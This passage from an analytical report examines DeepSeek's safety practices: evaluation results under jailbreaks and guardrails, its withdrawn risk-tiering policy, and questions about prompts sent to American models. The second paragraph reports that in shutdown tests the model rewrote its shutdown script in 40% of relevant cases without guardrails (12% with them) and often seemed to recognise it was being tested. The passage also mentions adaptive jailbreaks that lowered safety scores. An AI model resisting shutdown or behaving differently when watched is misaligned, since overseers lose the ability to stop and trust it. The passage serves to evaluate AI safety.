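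This improvement is among the best evidence that DeepSeek maintains safety behaviour. Accidental copying explains it poorly, because a company that ignored refusals would be more likely to lose them during further training than to strengthen them. The answers that DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude in July 2026 probably came too late to explain it. DeepSeek may, however, have made the improvement to meet a legal duty.

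The same evaluation shows how much of the protection depends on the service. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests of whether the model would resist being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. With guardrails on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek's investment has evidently protected its own service better than the copies that other people run.

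DeepSeek's record on fixes is harder to interpret. Struppek and colleagues reused the V3.2 jailbreak on V4-Pro in May 2026, which suggests that DeepSeek had not been checking for problems that outsiders had already found. The August version, released three months after they published, was safer. This may have been a response to criticism, but DeepSeek could have planned the work earlier. Running the same test on the August version would show whether it fixed that weakness.

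DeepSeek's risk policy would be useful evidence of intent if the company followed it. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek says in the policy that it screens and cleans its pre-training data, then uses high-quality labelled data in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model itself safer. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), the company also promises to find the cause of any unexpected fall in a model's safety scores and adjust the training data, the training method or its detection systems, which is almost exactly what maintaining a behaviour means.

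The policy is less strict about which models DeepSeek may release. It sorts them into three levels by comparing them with competitors' models in each risk area. If a model is below the strongest open-weight model (L1), DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. At L2, Liu reports, the ethics committee must approve the release. If a model matches or exceeds the frontier (L3), DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing its weights. Concordia AI found V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek reached the same conclusion, V4-Pro would be at L1, and weak refusals under attack might not delay its release.

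DeepSeek posted the policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. By the next day it had disappeared from the company's website, according to the Chinese news outlet 观察者网, which compared images of the page from both days but gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document, or to calm developers who feared that it would stop publishing its weights. Until the company restores or replaces the policy, the text is better evidence of what DeepSeek considered committing to than of what it will do. Liu also doubts that AI companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with commercial interests.

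The prompts DeepSeek sent to American models are the records most likely to settle whether it copied refusals deliberately. If they included thousands of dangerous requests, with instructions to refuse each one and explain why, DeepSeek was using a rival to build safety behaviour. If they included jailbreaks aimed at getting dangerous answers, it was doing nearly the opposite. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would require the US government to identify the companies responsible and catalogue their methods. The findings would help with the question of intent only if they described what the prompts asked for, not just how many there were.
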